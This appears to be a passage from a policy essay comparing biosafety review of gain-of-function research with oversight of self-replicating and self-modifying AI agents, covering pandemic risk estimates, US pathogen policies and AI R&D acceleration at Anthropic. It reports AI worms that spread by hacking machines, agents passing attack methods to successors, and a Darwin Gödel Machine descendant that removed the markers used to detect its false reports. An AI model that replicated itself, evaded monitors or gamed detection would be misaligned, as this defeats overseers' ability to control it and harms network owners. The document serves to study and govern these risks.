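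Testing is also the main way to learn about the danger. Biologists can study natural outbreaks, but there has been no natural outbreak of self-replicating AI. *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a 2023 essay by researchers at Anthropic, extends this argument to AI systems that deceive the people training them. The researchers saw almost no strong evidence for the failures that worried them most, and proposed deliberately building flawed models to study those failures in the laboratory. In a later review attached to the essay, a reader judged that such experiments had proved very fruitful.

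This defence is convincing for most flawed models. A small model that has learned to deceive a weak overseer is no more dangerous outside the laboratory than inside it. The defence is less convincing for a replicator, because the flaw under study is the ability to escape. Researchers can often learn what they need more safely, for instance by testing the steps separately, as AISI did, or by leaving out the software that finds the next target. An outside reviewer would mostly be useful for checking whether they had considered such alternatives.

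### The dispute over influenza

To decide whether review is worth its cost, one would like to know how much harm an experiment might do:

expected harm = chance of escape × chance of spread after escape × size of harm

Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated the chance that a laboratory infection during research on transmissible, virulent influenza would cause a pandemic. US laboratories working with listed pathogens had reported four infections at biosafety level 3 in about 2,044 laboratory-years, or 0.2% per laboratory-year. Published models put the chance that one infected worker would start a global outbreak at 5% to 60%. Multiplying these gives a roughly 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year.

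They estimated the harm by assuming that 24% to 38% of seven billion people would catch the virus and that 1% to 60% of those infected would die. These figures give about 17 million to 1.6 billion deaths. The paper gives 2 million to 1.4 billion, but the lower figure appears to be a slip, since it doesn't follow from the inputs. The final estimate is 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory per year of this work.

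In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), Fouchier replied with an estimate for the Rotterdam laboratory. None of the reported infections involved a virus, so he started from less than one infection per 70,000 person-years. He divided this by 10 for the laboratory's sealed cabinets, training and other precautions, then reduced it by 65% for vaccination and by a further 80% for prompt antiviral treatment. For the chance of spread, he started from the same 5% to 60%. He divided it by 100 because a vaccinated and treated worker would shed less virus, by another 100 because the worker would be in quarantine, and by 2 because the virus had adapted to ferrets.

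| Input | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an infection, per laboratory-year | 0.2% | Below 0.0001% | 2,000-fold |
| Chance that the infection spreads | 5% to 60% | 0.00025% to 0.003% | 20,000-fold |
| Chance of both, per laboratory-year | 0.01% to 0.1% | Less than once in 33 billion years | About 40 million-fold |
| Deaths if it spreads | 17 million to 1.6 billion | Lower, but no figure | Unknown |

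Even assuming the worst pandemic in Lipsitch and Inglesby's range, Fouchier's probabilities give less than 0.05 expected deaths per laboratory-year. Most of the gap between the two estimates comes from their different chances of spread. Three of Fouchier's round numbers, the 10 and the two 100s, multiply to 100,000. Without them, the estimates would still differ by a factor of about 400.

Lipsitch and Inglesby, in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* (2015), call Fouchier's factor of 10 and his factor of 100 for quarantine arbitrary, and think that vaccines and drugs would reduce infectiousness by a factor of 5 to 8 at best. Their main objection is that his safeguards work only if someone notices the exposure and it happens in the prepared laboratory. In three accidents at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2014, staff sent material out of containment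 because they wrongly believed it was harmless or free of a dangerous virus. Workers at the receiving laboratory would have had no vaccine, antiviral drugs or quarantine. One mislabelled tube can therefore make all the safeguards fail together, but Fouchier multiplied their effects, which in effect assumes that they fail independently.

They also argue that a very low estimate has to allow for the chance that the calculation itself is wrong. If *p* is the estimate, *q* the chance that the model behind it is wrong, and *p′* the true risk in that case, then

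corrected risk = (1 − *q*) × *p* + *q* × *p′*

Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that Fouchier's model is wrong and that Lipsitch and Inglesby's lower figure of 0.01% is right. The corrected risk is about one pandemic in ten million laboratory-years, over 3,000 times Fouchier's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that his model is wrong. One-in-a-billion estimates of any kind therefore deserve suspicion, including reassuring ones about AI.

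The risk also depends on the number of laboratories. Klotz (2015) calculated the chance of at least one infection if 30 laboratories did such work for ten years. The chance is 45% at the 0.2% rate and 0.03% at Fouchier's rate. Fouchier, in *Reply to “Comments on Fouchier’s calculation of risk and elapsed time”* (2015), did not accept Klotz's points as grounds for restricting one line of virus research. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific later made a much more detailed assessment, which *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* summarises. The assessment put the chance of a pandemic from accidents in all such US research at 0.002% to 0.1% a year, still a 50-fold range.

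These figures all concern accidents. Gryphon judged deliberate misuse to be about as serious, but the ethical analysis *Gain-of-Function Research* describes its risks as difficult or even impossible to estimate with confidence, because nobody can predict what malicious people will do.

### The same calculation for AI

For AI, none of the three inputs is well known. Estimating the chance of escape requires counts of both accidents and experiments, and there is no public register of replication experiments. Individual studies are too small to help. The Toronto worm stayed inside its test network in all 15 runs. When an event has not happened in *n* trials, the standard 95% upper limit on its probability is about 3/*n*, which here is 20% per run. The true chance was surely far lower, because the researchers had isolated the network carefully. But that argument, like Fouchier's, relies on the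 quality of the safeguards, and the 15 runs alone can't confirm it.

The chance of spread is the least certain input, as it was for influenza. An escaped worm keeps spreading only if each copy makes more than one new copy, on average, before someone removes it. Clark estimates that a single attack by the Toronto worm succeeded from start to finish about 37% of the time. At that rate, each copy would need to attack about three vulnerable machines to replace itself. But the researchers had put a weakness on every machine. If only one machine in a hundred had a usable weakness, and the worm couldn't tell which, each copy would need to attack about 270. Nobody has measured how common vulnerable machines are on real networks, or how quickly their owners would notice.

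Copies also need hardware and power. A flu virus can get what it needs from any human body, while an AI-driven worm needs machines that can run a model. Each machine's owner can turn it off, but the copies on other machines keep running. The Toronto worm was also slow. It took about five days to reach half the network because it needed hundreds of model queries for each target. This gives defenders more time than an ordinary worm would, although Guan and colleagues expect that time to shrink as hardware and models improve.

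It is easier to set a lower bound on the harm than an upper one. The NotPetya and WannaCry worms caused billions of dollars in damage and disrupted hospitals. An AI-driven worm might do less harm if it were slow and conspicuous, or more if it could choose its targets. For pathogens, death rates from past pandemics help estimate the upper bound, but AI replication has no equivalent. Reviewers can therefore rank AI experiments by risk, but a figure for expected harm would mostly reflect the assumptions of whoever calculated it.

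### Patches and public models

The strongest argument against treating AI like a pathogen is that people can repair software. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) disclosed flaws to the maintainers of the affected agent software before publication, and withheld the details that would help an attacker until fixes were available. Biologists who discover how a virus could become more transmissible have no maintainer who can fix the problem. The nearest thing to a patch is a vaccine, which takes much longer to make and distribute. Publishing a dangerous finding can therefore do more good in computing than in virology.

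But a patch only helps if people install it. The flaw that WannaCry and NotPetya exploited had a patch months before either worm struck. Many weaknesses that an AI-driven worm can use, such as poor passwords and badly configured permissions, have no patch. Public warnings also help attackers. The Toronto worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts on machines it attacked using newly published advisories.

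Open-weight models also weaken the comparison. If an agent running a public model escapes, it releases no model that people couldn't already download, and a ban on experiments with that model would not stop criminals from using it. Lipsitch makes a similar exception in biology for some gain-of-function work on a virus already infecting millions of people a day. With public models, the main concern is the harness and the damage that escaped copies do. But if a developer gives an agent access to unreleased weights, an escape could put those weights on a stranger's computer, and nobody could take them back.

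## AI systems that produce modified successors

Estimates of the harm an escaped agent could do assume that its copies resemble the agent the researchers tested. That assumption fails if the agent modifies its copies. In automated descendant generation, one AI system produces another, and people do few or none of the steps. The descendant may be an exact copy; a copy with changed code, prompt or notes; a copy with retrained weights; or a new model that an older model largely designed and trained.

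### Four kinds of descendant

An exact copy has the same weights, code and prompt as its parent. The Qwen agents in Palisade's tests came close to making exact copies, since they installed their own weights on the machines they captured. Reviewers can easily check such a copy with a hash, a short string computed from a file. Any change to the file changes the hash, so matching hashes show that two sets of weights are identical. The copy may still act differently from its parent because it runs on another machine, with access to different files and passwords.

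An agent can also leave the weights unchanged and modify the software around them, by editing its code or prompt or by leaving notes for its successor. In Zhou and Freeman's October 2026 study, agents passed notes from one generation to the next. A note could give a successor a password or a method of attack that its parent had spent hours finding, and the hash of the weights would still match.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of coding agents that edit their own code. The system starts with one agent, which produces a new agent by changing its own code. It tests the new agent on programming problems, adds it to an archive if it still works, and picks parents for the next round from that archive. Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, rose from 20% to 50%. The language model inside the agents stayed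 the same throughout, and the improved agent also did better when the researchers put a different model inside it, so much of the gain came from changes to the agent's code.

Retraining changes the weights themselves. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues at MIT trained a model to write its own training data, then updated its weights using that data. Its accuracy on questions about passages it could no longer see rose to 47%, compared with 33.5% when it trained on the passages alone. But as the updates accumulated, the model got worse at earlier tasks. A retrained successor might lose its tendency to refuse dangerous requests in the same way.

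Hashes are much less useful here. Any retraining produces a new hash, whether it changed the model's behaviour completely or hardly at all. An engineer can often tell what a change to a program will do by reading the code, but comparing billions of weights reveals almost nothing about how a model's behaviour will change, so reviewers would have to test the new model.

### AI's share of model development

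A new model can differ from its predecessor in every respect, including its structure and training data. People still run the development of new models at the leading laboratories, but AI does a fast-growing share of the work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well they oversee their agents, and how they divide their computing power.

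Anthropic rates AI involvement in its AI research and development on a scale from AL0 (no involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026), Claude led about 26% of this work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work and fully autonomous in none of it.

These figures come largely from Claude. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records, had Claude investigate how people and AI carried them out, and had a separate Claude model assign the levels. If both models overrate Claude's role in the same way, the method won't detect the error. The 26% figure also doesn't show whether Claude led the parts of the work that mattered most to the next model.

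METR followed in November with an outside check, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which its evaluators spent eleven weeks at the company. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

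The published evidence is a composite benchmark score, which rose 1.9 times as fast as before. Other methods of analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, and if the effects add up, AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7 times the old one. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although staff described "signs of life".

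Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that AI must be speeding up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) Capabilities grow through better software and through more computing power. If each had contributed half of past growth, and computing power kept growing at its old rate, software would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Research also needs computing power for experiments, so Cotra uses a simple model in which

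research output = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

To triple output with the same computing power, labour must grow ninefold. Cotra's range is four to nine, and the estimate rises to about ten because ideas get harder to find. This estimate is close to the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic staff reported in informal Slack polls, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Cotra's estimate depends heavily on the assumption that labour and computing power matter equally. If the estimate is roughly right, Anthropic's current models already supply much of the labour behind its next ones.

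Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. This included estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers. METR could disclose where a redaction mattered to its findings. But Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR worked from records and interviews, and neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

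The findings mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Cotra describes the threshold as met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI automation is a plausible cause. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI below a factor of two. The private version was less certain. It called a speed-up above two plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its main indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

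In the week METR published its report, Anthropic said in its share offering filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra compared METR's report with the policy and concluded that the company already appeared to have crossed it. METR's factor of two does not show this by itself, because the policy refers to the fastest earlier rate of progress. METR instead compared recent progress with the whole period from March 2024, which may have included a slow stretch for Anthropic. A threshold like this leaves the company a lot of room to decide when it has crossed it. METR (2026) had already judged in May that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the same risks, partly because of weaknesses in a survey of how staff used the models.

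### Approving something that changes

When a committee approves an experiment, it approves the subject as described. In biology this may be a particular strain of virus, and in AI it would be a particular model with its harness, prompt and network. Once the subject produces descendants that differ from the description, it is unclear what the committee has approved.

Virologists have the same problem with serial passage. They infect one host, use virus from it to infect the next, and repeat. Copying errors create variants, and those that multiply best make up more of each new sample, so the virus adapts without anyone designing the changes. Fouchier's ferret experiment used this method. Passage can also make a virus safer for people, depending on what the procedure favours. In the 1930s Max Theiler developed a yellow fever vaccine from a strain that had lost most of its ability to cause disease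 after being grown repeatedly in mouse and chick embryo tissue.

The Darwin Gödel Machine also selects among variants. When its developers asked it to reduce cases in which an agent falsely reported using a tool, one descendant got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers used to detect the false reports. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, warn more generally that autonomous agents are very good at finding ways to earn a reward without doing what the reward's designers wanted. Reviewers should therefore look closely at the score that decides which descendants survive, since a poorly chosen score can select for agents that evade monitoring.

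The comparison has limits. Most mutations are small, but an agent can rewrite a whole tool or give its successor a new goal in one step. However, researchers can store every version of an agent and restore an old one. The Darwin Gödel Machine's developers could trace the missing markers through such an archive. A virologist can freeze and sequence samples from each passage, but can't undo what has happened in an infected host.

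Because viruses are unpredictable, the P3CO framework relied on what a project could reasonably be expected to create and didn't require researchers to list every mutation in advance. Reviewers could treat an AI lineage similarly by approving a range of descendants and requiring the researchers to stop if one falls outside it.

### Too many descendants to review singly

Suppose an approved agent produces three successors, each of these produces three more, and the process runs for five generations:

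3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 363 descendants

METR (2026) made what it called a preliminary assessment of one model, Claude Mythos 5.1, before its release. It used scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview and its own tests over 10 business days of access. If each of the 363 descendants took 10 business days, one team would need about 14 years. A small experimental agent needs far less scrutiny, but reviewing all 363 for an hour each would still take one person nine working weeks. At the pace of Palisade's chain of copies, five generations would take about five hours to produce.

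Reviewers could test a random sample instead. Suppose a dangerous change appears in one of the first three successors and all its descendants inherit it. The change then affects 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 systems, a third of the lineage, and a sample of 10 has about a 98% chance of including at least one. But if the change first appears in a single member of the last generation, the same sample has less than a 3% chance of finding it. Because sampling is likely to miss late changes, the last generation needs separate tests before anyone uses it.

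### Rules for a lineage

A cap on generations is the simplest rule. Stopping after two generations would reduce the 363 descendants to 12. It would also limit the build-up of small improvements. An agent whose success rate rises by a fifth in each generation is about 2.5 times as successful after five generations. But a cap would not prevent a large change in a single generation, and a company could hardly accept one for its main models, since it would eventually have to stop using AI to build them. Agents that can edit their own code might also remove a generation counter, so the limit should be enforced outside their reach. In the Toronto experiment, Guan and colleagues did this for network controls by enforcing them through the software running the virtual machines.

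Another option is to require a new review when a measured ability changes. NIH tried this in 2016 with a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a nonprofit that supported coronavirus research in Wuhan. The terms required the researchers to stop and notify the agency if an engineered virus grew more than ten times as well as its parent strain. In 2021, NIH said that EcoHealth had failed to report such a result promptly, which EcoHealth disputed. Such a rule relies on the researchers to measure the change, recognise it and report it.

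Reviewers should measure a successor's improvement against the original approved agent rather than its parent. If a 25% improvement over the parent triggers review, a lineage that improves by 20% in every generation never triggers it. Measuring against the original agent would trigger review in the second generation, when the total improvement reaches 44%.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) also finds that abilities that help with AI research are getting harder to measure. When a model already solves nearly every problem in a test, a much stronger successor may score about the same. The trigger should therefore include changes that anyone can observe without a benchmark, such as new weights, a new tool or access to another network. It should also cover lost safeguards, because a successor may stop refusing dangerous requests without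 becoming more capable.

A register of lineages would record each descendant's parent, what changed, where it runs and whether anyone has shut it down. Software can record most of this automatically. A register prevents nothing by itself, but it would let researchers who find a fault in one system trace the others that share it. For large companies, it would have to include unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at public models could argue that progress has barely sped up, apart from one jump, but the internal models make that argument untenable.

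Companies would probably resist publishing such a register, for the reason Anthropic gave for its redactions, but they could show it to a reviewer in confidence. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access to internal systems comparable to that of its own risk staff. But if the company can still decide what the evaluators publish, the public will again have to take a lot on trust.

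A ban on unattended runs would have ruled out the Toronto experiment as conducted, because each run lasted seven days without human help. "Attended" would also be hard to define. Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by its agents in August 2026, and an automatic monitor blocked about one action in 47,000. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and people read roughly the 50 most serious, IT之家 reports. People could not watch every action at that scale, so a strict ban would either stop the work or lead companies to count automatic monitoring as attendance.

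A better version would require a person to approve each new generation before it starts. In the example above, this takes five decisions instead of 363. At each pause, the researchers could test a sample, compare it with the original agent and examine the systems they intend to use as parents. This would suit self-editing and retraining experiments, where a pause would disrupt little, but would be a poor fit for a worm experiment, where the researchers want to see how the worm spreads when nobody intervenes. A worm experiment would have to rely instead on a sealed network and a reliable way to shut it down.

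### Where reviewable research begins

These rules should not apply to every use of AI in building AI. Requiring review of every project that had any help from AI would cover more than 90% of Anthropic's research and development, while requiring it only for fully autonomous work would cover none. If the threshold had been AI-led work, review would have covered almost none of the company's work in February 2026 and a quarter of it by August, a change too fast for any review body to handle.

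It makes more sense to ask who decides that a successor should exist and run. An engineer who has Claude write training code, reads the results and chooses whether to train the model is doing ordinary development. If an agent edits itself, tests the results and starts the next round from the best version, no person makes that choice. Tomašev and colleagues similarly define an "AI scientist" as a system that plans and carries out research in a closed loop with minimal human supervision.

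Many closed loops are harmless. An agent that repeatedly retrains a small image classifier on a computer with no network connection does not need committee review. Review is worthwhile when the loop runs without a person's decision and its successors could also do damage outside the experiment, for instance because they can break into machines or use the internet. This criterion would cover a self-editing hacking agent in a university laboratory but exclude nearly all the AI-assisted programming that companies do today.

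Frontier model development mostly falls outside that line for now, since people still decide what to train, and the companies' own safety policies apply instead. But a company may hand those decisions over to AI systems one at a time, without running any experiment that it would think to submit for review. If an engineer approves every proposal without reading it, the AI system is in effect already making the decisions. Reviewers would therefore need a set time to ask who made the decisions behind a new model. One candidate is the day the model becomes available to most of the company's employees, because by then it can already be helping to build its successor, even if it hasn't been released. Brinsa singles out this date as among the most useful in METR's assessment.

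## How pathogen research is sorted by risk

Since 2012, US officials have written four definitions of the dangerous pathogen research that requires review. The definitions have caused problems throughout, because researchers and regulators have disagreed about whether they covered particular experiments and because they have left out some risky work.

### Agents, effects and containment

The simplest way to define a category is to list the dangerous microbes. A researcher working with the Ebola virus can look it up and know that the rule applies without expert judgement. But a list treats every project on a listed microbe alike, whether the researchers are making it more infectious or testing a disinfectant on it. It also misses dangers its writers didn't think of. In 2018, David Evans and colleagues at the University of Alberta published a method for building horsepox, a relative of smallpox,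 from DNA fragments ordered from a company. The US lists include smallpox but not horsepox, though much the same method would probably work for both.

Officials can instead sort experiments by their expected effect, such as making a microbe spread more easily. This approach covers microbes nobody has listed and lets harmless work on listed ones go ahead. However, someone has to predict the result, and researchers usually run an experiment because they don't know what will happen.

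The remaining option is to sort work by the containment it needs. NIH's current guidelines put microbes into four risk groups, according to how ill they make people and whether treatments exist. The risk group is a starting point for choosing the biosafety level, but the procedure matters too. HIV is in risk group 3, but hospital laboratories test blood for it at biosafety level 2. Growing it in large quantities requires level 3. NIH has proposed extending the guidelines beyond genetic engineering to cover unmodified microbes that cause human disease, as well as toxins and prions (misfolded proteins that can transmit disease).

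Containment reduces the risk of accidents but not of misuse. The horsepox virus posed little danger to the people who built it, but the worry was what others could learn from the paper. Assigning a containment level also doesn't settle whether anyone should do the experiment.

AI replication experiments could be sorted in any of these ways. A list of named models would be the weakest, because it would go out of date within months and a little retraining would turn a listed model into an unlisted one.

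### Listed agents with listed effects

The first DURC policy combined a list with a set of effects. The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use*, issued in 2012, names 15 agents and toxins, including the Ebola virus, highly pathogenic bird flu and the anthrax bacterium. It also names seven effects, such as making an agent more transmissible or resistant to treatment. A project was within scope only if it used a listed agent and produced, aimed to produce or was "reasonably anticipated to produce" a listed effect. Officials then had to decide whether others could directly misapply the results to cause serious harm. The full test was therefore

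DURC = listed agent AND listed effect AND results open to direct misuse

Each of the three conditions reduces the number of projects that need review, but a project that doesn't meet one of them is exempt, however clearly it meets the other two. The DURC policy's list had no coronaviruses, although SARS had killed nearly 800 people in 2002 and 2003. When Covid arrived, the policy would not have covered an experiment to make the new virus more transmissible.

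### Enhanced potential pandemic pathogens

The P3CO framework of 2017 defined the pathogens it covered by their properties, not by a list. Its definition follows the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Recommended Policy Guidance for Departmental Development of Review Mechanisms* (2017), which builds on NSABB's 2016 proposals. A potential pandemic pathogen had to be "likely highly transmissible" and likely capable of wide, uncontrollable spread among people. It also had to be "likely highly virulent", meaning likely to cause significant illness or death. An enhanced potential pandemic pathogen was one that resulted from making a pathogen more transmissible or more virulent.

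The framework exempted natural pathogens, whatever their pandemic potential. It also exempted changes made during surveillance, such as sampling and sequencing, and during vaccine development, such as producing fast-growing strains. The vaccine exemption had a good reason, since manufacturers need new flu strains that grow well and a long review could delay a vaccine. But it depended on the purpose of the work, which doesn't change how dangerous an altered virus is if it escapes. An equivalent exemption for AI safety research would cover nearly every published replication experiment.

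### Boston University's hybrid coronavirus

In October 2022, researchers at Boston University posted a preprint on why the Omicron variant of SARS-CoV-2 caused milder illness than the original virus. They replaced the original virus's spike, the surface protein it uses to enter cells, with Omicron's. Then they infected mice that carried the human receptor for the virus. The original virus killed all the mice, Omicron killed none, and the hybrid, or chimera, killed 80%. The researchers concluded that Omicron's mildness came mostly from changes outside the spike.

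Whether the researchers had enhanced a pathogen depends on which virus the hybrid is compared with. In mice, it was less lethal than the original virus but much more lethal than Omicron. It also had Omicron's spike, which evades much of the immunity people had from vaccines and earlier infections. The mouse results are a poor guide to the danger for people, because these mice are extremely sensitive to the virus. The original virus killed all of them, but at most about 1% of infected people.

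The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, part of the NIH, provided some of the team's funding. Emily Erbelding, an official there, told the news site STAT that the team had not described this experiment in its grant applications or made clear in its progress reports that the work might enhance a pandemic pathogen. The institute would have wanted to discuss the plan in advance and decide whether it needed P3CO review.

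The university replied that it had no duty to tell the institute. It said it had paid for the experiments itself and that the institute's money had only helped develop the tools. It also denied that the experiments were gain-of-function research, since the hybrid killed fewer mice than the original virus. The university's biosafety committee and the city's public health commission had approved the work, which the team did at biosafety level 3.

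The university's reading of the P3CO definition was reasonable, because the definition didn't specify what to compare a hybrid with. But the original virus was a poor baseline for judging the danger. By 2022 it had almost stopped circulating and most people had some immunity to it. The danger of an escape would have depended on how the hybrid compared with the viruses people were already catching. Reviewers of AI research will need a similar rule that compares a modified agent with publicly available agents, because comparing it with the approved original shows how much it has changed but not how much danger an escape would add.

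Genetic Literacy Project's *COVID research transparency* (2022) reports that other scientists had manipulated coronaviruses in similar ways, and that government researchers ran one of those experiments. Gillum and Vogel (2022) argue that officials repeatedly wait until such experiments make headlines before investigating them. They blame this partly on the lack of standard internal review procedures and an agreed definition of a biosafety officer's job. A clearer definition of risky research would therefore have solved only part of the problem.

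### Milder pathogens and the 2024 categories

The government had already asked the NSABB in February 2022 to evaluate the P3CO framework and the DURC policies, including their definitions. The board concluded that P3CO put too much emphasis on pathogens that are both highly transmissible and highly virulent (NSABB, 2023). As a result, officials could overlook research that started from a milder pathogen and made it capable of causing a pandemic.

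The board recommended reviewing work on any pathogen if the result was likely to pose a severe threat, even if it was only moderately transmissible or virulent. Covid had shown why this mattered, since it kills a far smaller share of patients than smallpox or Ebola but did enormous damage because it spread so easily (Zimmer and Mueller, 2022). The board also wanted to end the blanket exemptions for surveillance and vaccine work.

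The White House adopted part of this in May 2024. Its new rules covered more studies than before but were narrower than a proposal from the previous year, according to a *Science* article excerpted in University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). The rules sorted research into two categories.

Category 1 replaced the old DURC test. It still required a listed agent, a listed effect and a risk of misuse, but the lists grew to nine effects and many more agents. ASCP's *White House Announces Tighter Regulations For Research On Dangerous Microbes And Toxins* (2024) describes the change as a move from a short list to broad groups of pathogens, with more attention to threats to crops and livestock.

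Category 2 replaced the P3CO definition. UCF's *Category 2* (2025), a University of Central Florida guide, gives the new wording. A pathogen with pandemic potential now needed only to be likely to spread widely and cause "moderate to severe disease or mortality". Experiments could produce an enhanced one by increasing transmissibility or virulence, or by weakening the protection people already had, "regardless of its progenitor agent". A project could therefore qualify even if it began with a harmless virus. Natural pathogens still did not count as enhanced.

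The guidance was also meant to protect routine work. Texas Tech University's appendix on Category 2 distinguishes basic studies, such as testing whether a virus binds to human receptors, from work involving serial transmission or the riskier kinds of serial passage. According to Zimmer and Mueller (2024), Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus and called it clearer and more specific than the old guidance. Many of the people who would have had to apply the new policy thought less highly of it.

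### The trouble with "reasonably anticipated"

All the tests up to 2024 depended heavily on what people could reasonably anticipate. Some wording like this is unavoidable when review comes before the experiment, but this wording sets no probability and doesn't specify whose expectation counts. Suppose an experiment has a 5% chance of making a virus more transmissible. It would be defensible for one committee to conclude that nobody should anticipate a result that will probably not happen, and for another to conclude that 5% is enough when the result could be a pandemic.

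Experts can also disagree about the probability itself. Before Fouchier's ferret experiment, virologists disputed whether H5N1 could adapt to spread among mammals at all, so a sceptic on a review committee could honestly have expected no dangerous result. The 2012 policy avoided this problem by also covering research that aimed to produce a listed effect, but the problem remained for accidental discoveries.

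In October 2024, Gillum and colleagues spent two days discussing the new policy with 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers. One participant asked how anyone was supposed to define "directly" or "reasonably". Another said that researchers change the host range of ordinary laboratory organisms "all the time", and worried about having to assess every strain of *E. coli* on campus. A third suggested borrowing the graded confidence levels that intelligence analysts use.

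The participants disagreed on a remedy. Some wanted a list of agents because staff need guidance, but one feared that "things that are outside the list are now automatically okay". Another thought people spent too long parsing words when they should follow the policy's intent. That requires everyone to understand the intent, and participants repeatedly asked what the government was worried about and wanted real cases to illustrate it.

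The workshop doesn't measure how often institutions would have reached different decisions, because the organisers had invited the participants and the policy never took effect. A government could measure this before issuing a rule by giving the same 20 proposals to several committees and comparing their answers. AI researchers have a further advantage because they can run an agent many times and measure how often it succeeds. But those runs may be the experiment that needed review, so researchers would have to start with a weaker agent or a simpler network.

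### "Dangerous gain-of-function" research

In the July 2026 policy, the U.S. Government defines dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research as work with a biological agent that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" at least one of seven outcomes:

1. making the agent's effects more harmful;
2. disrupting immunity to it or the effectiveness of a vaccine;
3. making it resistant to treatment or prevention, or harder to detect;
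4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
5. changing which species or tissues it infects;
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
7. recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

The work must also be able to cause "significant negative societal consequences". A footnote extends the first outcome to mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. Scientists disagree about whether to ban work on them at this stage, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网.

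The seven outcomes are nearly the same as the seven effects in the 2012 policy, but they now apply far more widely. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes a shift from a limited list of pathogens to the potential consequences of the research. The 2012 policy also excused experiments that disrupted immunity if they had a clinical or agricultural justification. The new definition has no such exception, although a footnote calls for weighing the benefits of research that contributes to medical countermeasures. The 2026 policy also bans federal funding for the research it covers, whereas the 2012 policy led to review.

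Without a list to narrow it, the definition of a biological agent includes any microorganism that can harm a living organism or spoil food or materials. Read literally, this covers bread mould and viruses that infect only bacteria. Researchers change which bacteria these viruses infect to develop treatments for infections, and this would count as the fifth outcome. Only the requirement of serious societal consequences keeps such work out of the banned category.

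The policy defines those consequences as substantial harm to public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. Its examples include a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system, and trade losses affecting a farm commodity. An "information hazard" can also count, so a dangerous publication might qualify even if no pathogen escaped.

The policy replaces "reasonably anticipated" with several degrees of likelihood. For research that could have serious consequences, they work roughly like this:

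| Likelihood of a listed outcome | Treatment |
|---|---|
| "Technically possible, but highly unlikely" | Outside both categories |
| "Non-trivial likelihood" | Potential DGOF: eligible for funding after independent review |
| "Substantial risk", or researchers seek or achieve the outcome | DGOF: ineligible for federal funding |

This is better than a single threshold, because uncertain cases go to review instead of straight to approval or a ban. The policy also makes clear that it means the expectations of people with expertise in the research. But it doesn't define "substantial risk", the phrase that separates a reviewable project from a banned one. A 5% chance of a pandemic pathogen could plausibly fall on either side.

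The Boston hybrid shows how much the four tests differ:

| Policy | Would it have covered the hybrid? |
|---|---|
| DURC, 2012 | No, because SARS-CoV-2 was not a listed agent |
| P3CO, 2017 | Disputed, because the answer depended on which virus one compared it with |
| Category 2, 2024 | Probably, because Omicron's spike helps the original virus evade existing immunity |
| DGOF, 2026 | Probably at least as potential DGOF, for the same reason |

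### International research of concern

The 2026 policy sorts foreign research largely by where it happens and who does it. The government will not fund "international research of concern", which means any life-science research in a "country of concern", or research elsewhere abroad by an institution or individual of concern. This applies regardless of how dangerous the experiment is. Because the policy's definition of life sciences covers all of biology, even a survey of wild flowers in a country of concern would be ineligible.

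The other part covers research that "could reasonably pose a threat" to health, the economy or security in a country with inadequate oversight. This research can receive funding after officials assess the threat and the institution's ability to manage it. So the government has dropped its list of microbes but still relies on lists of countries, institutions and people.

### Objections from both sides

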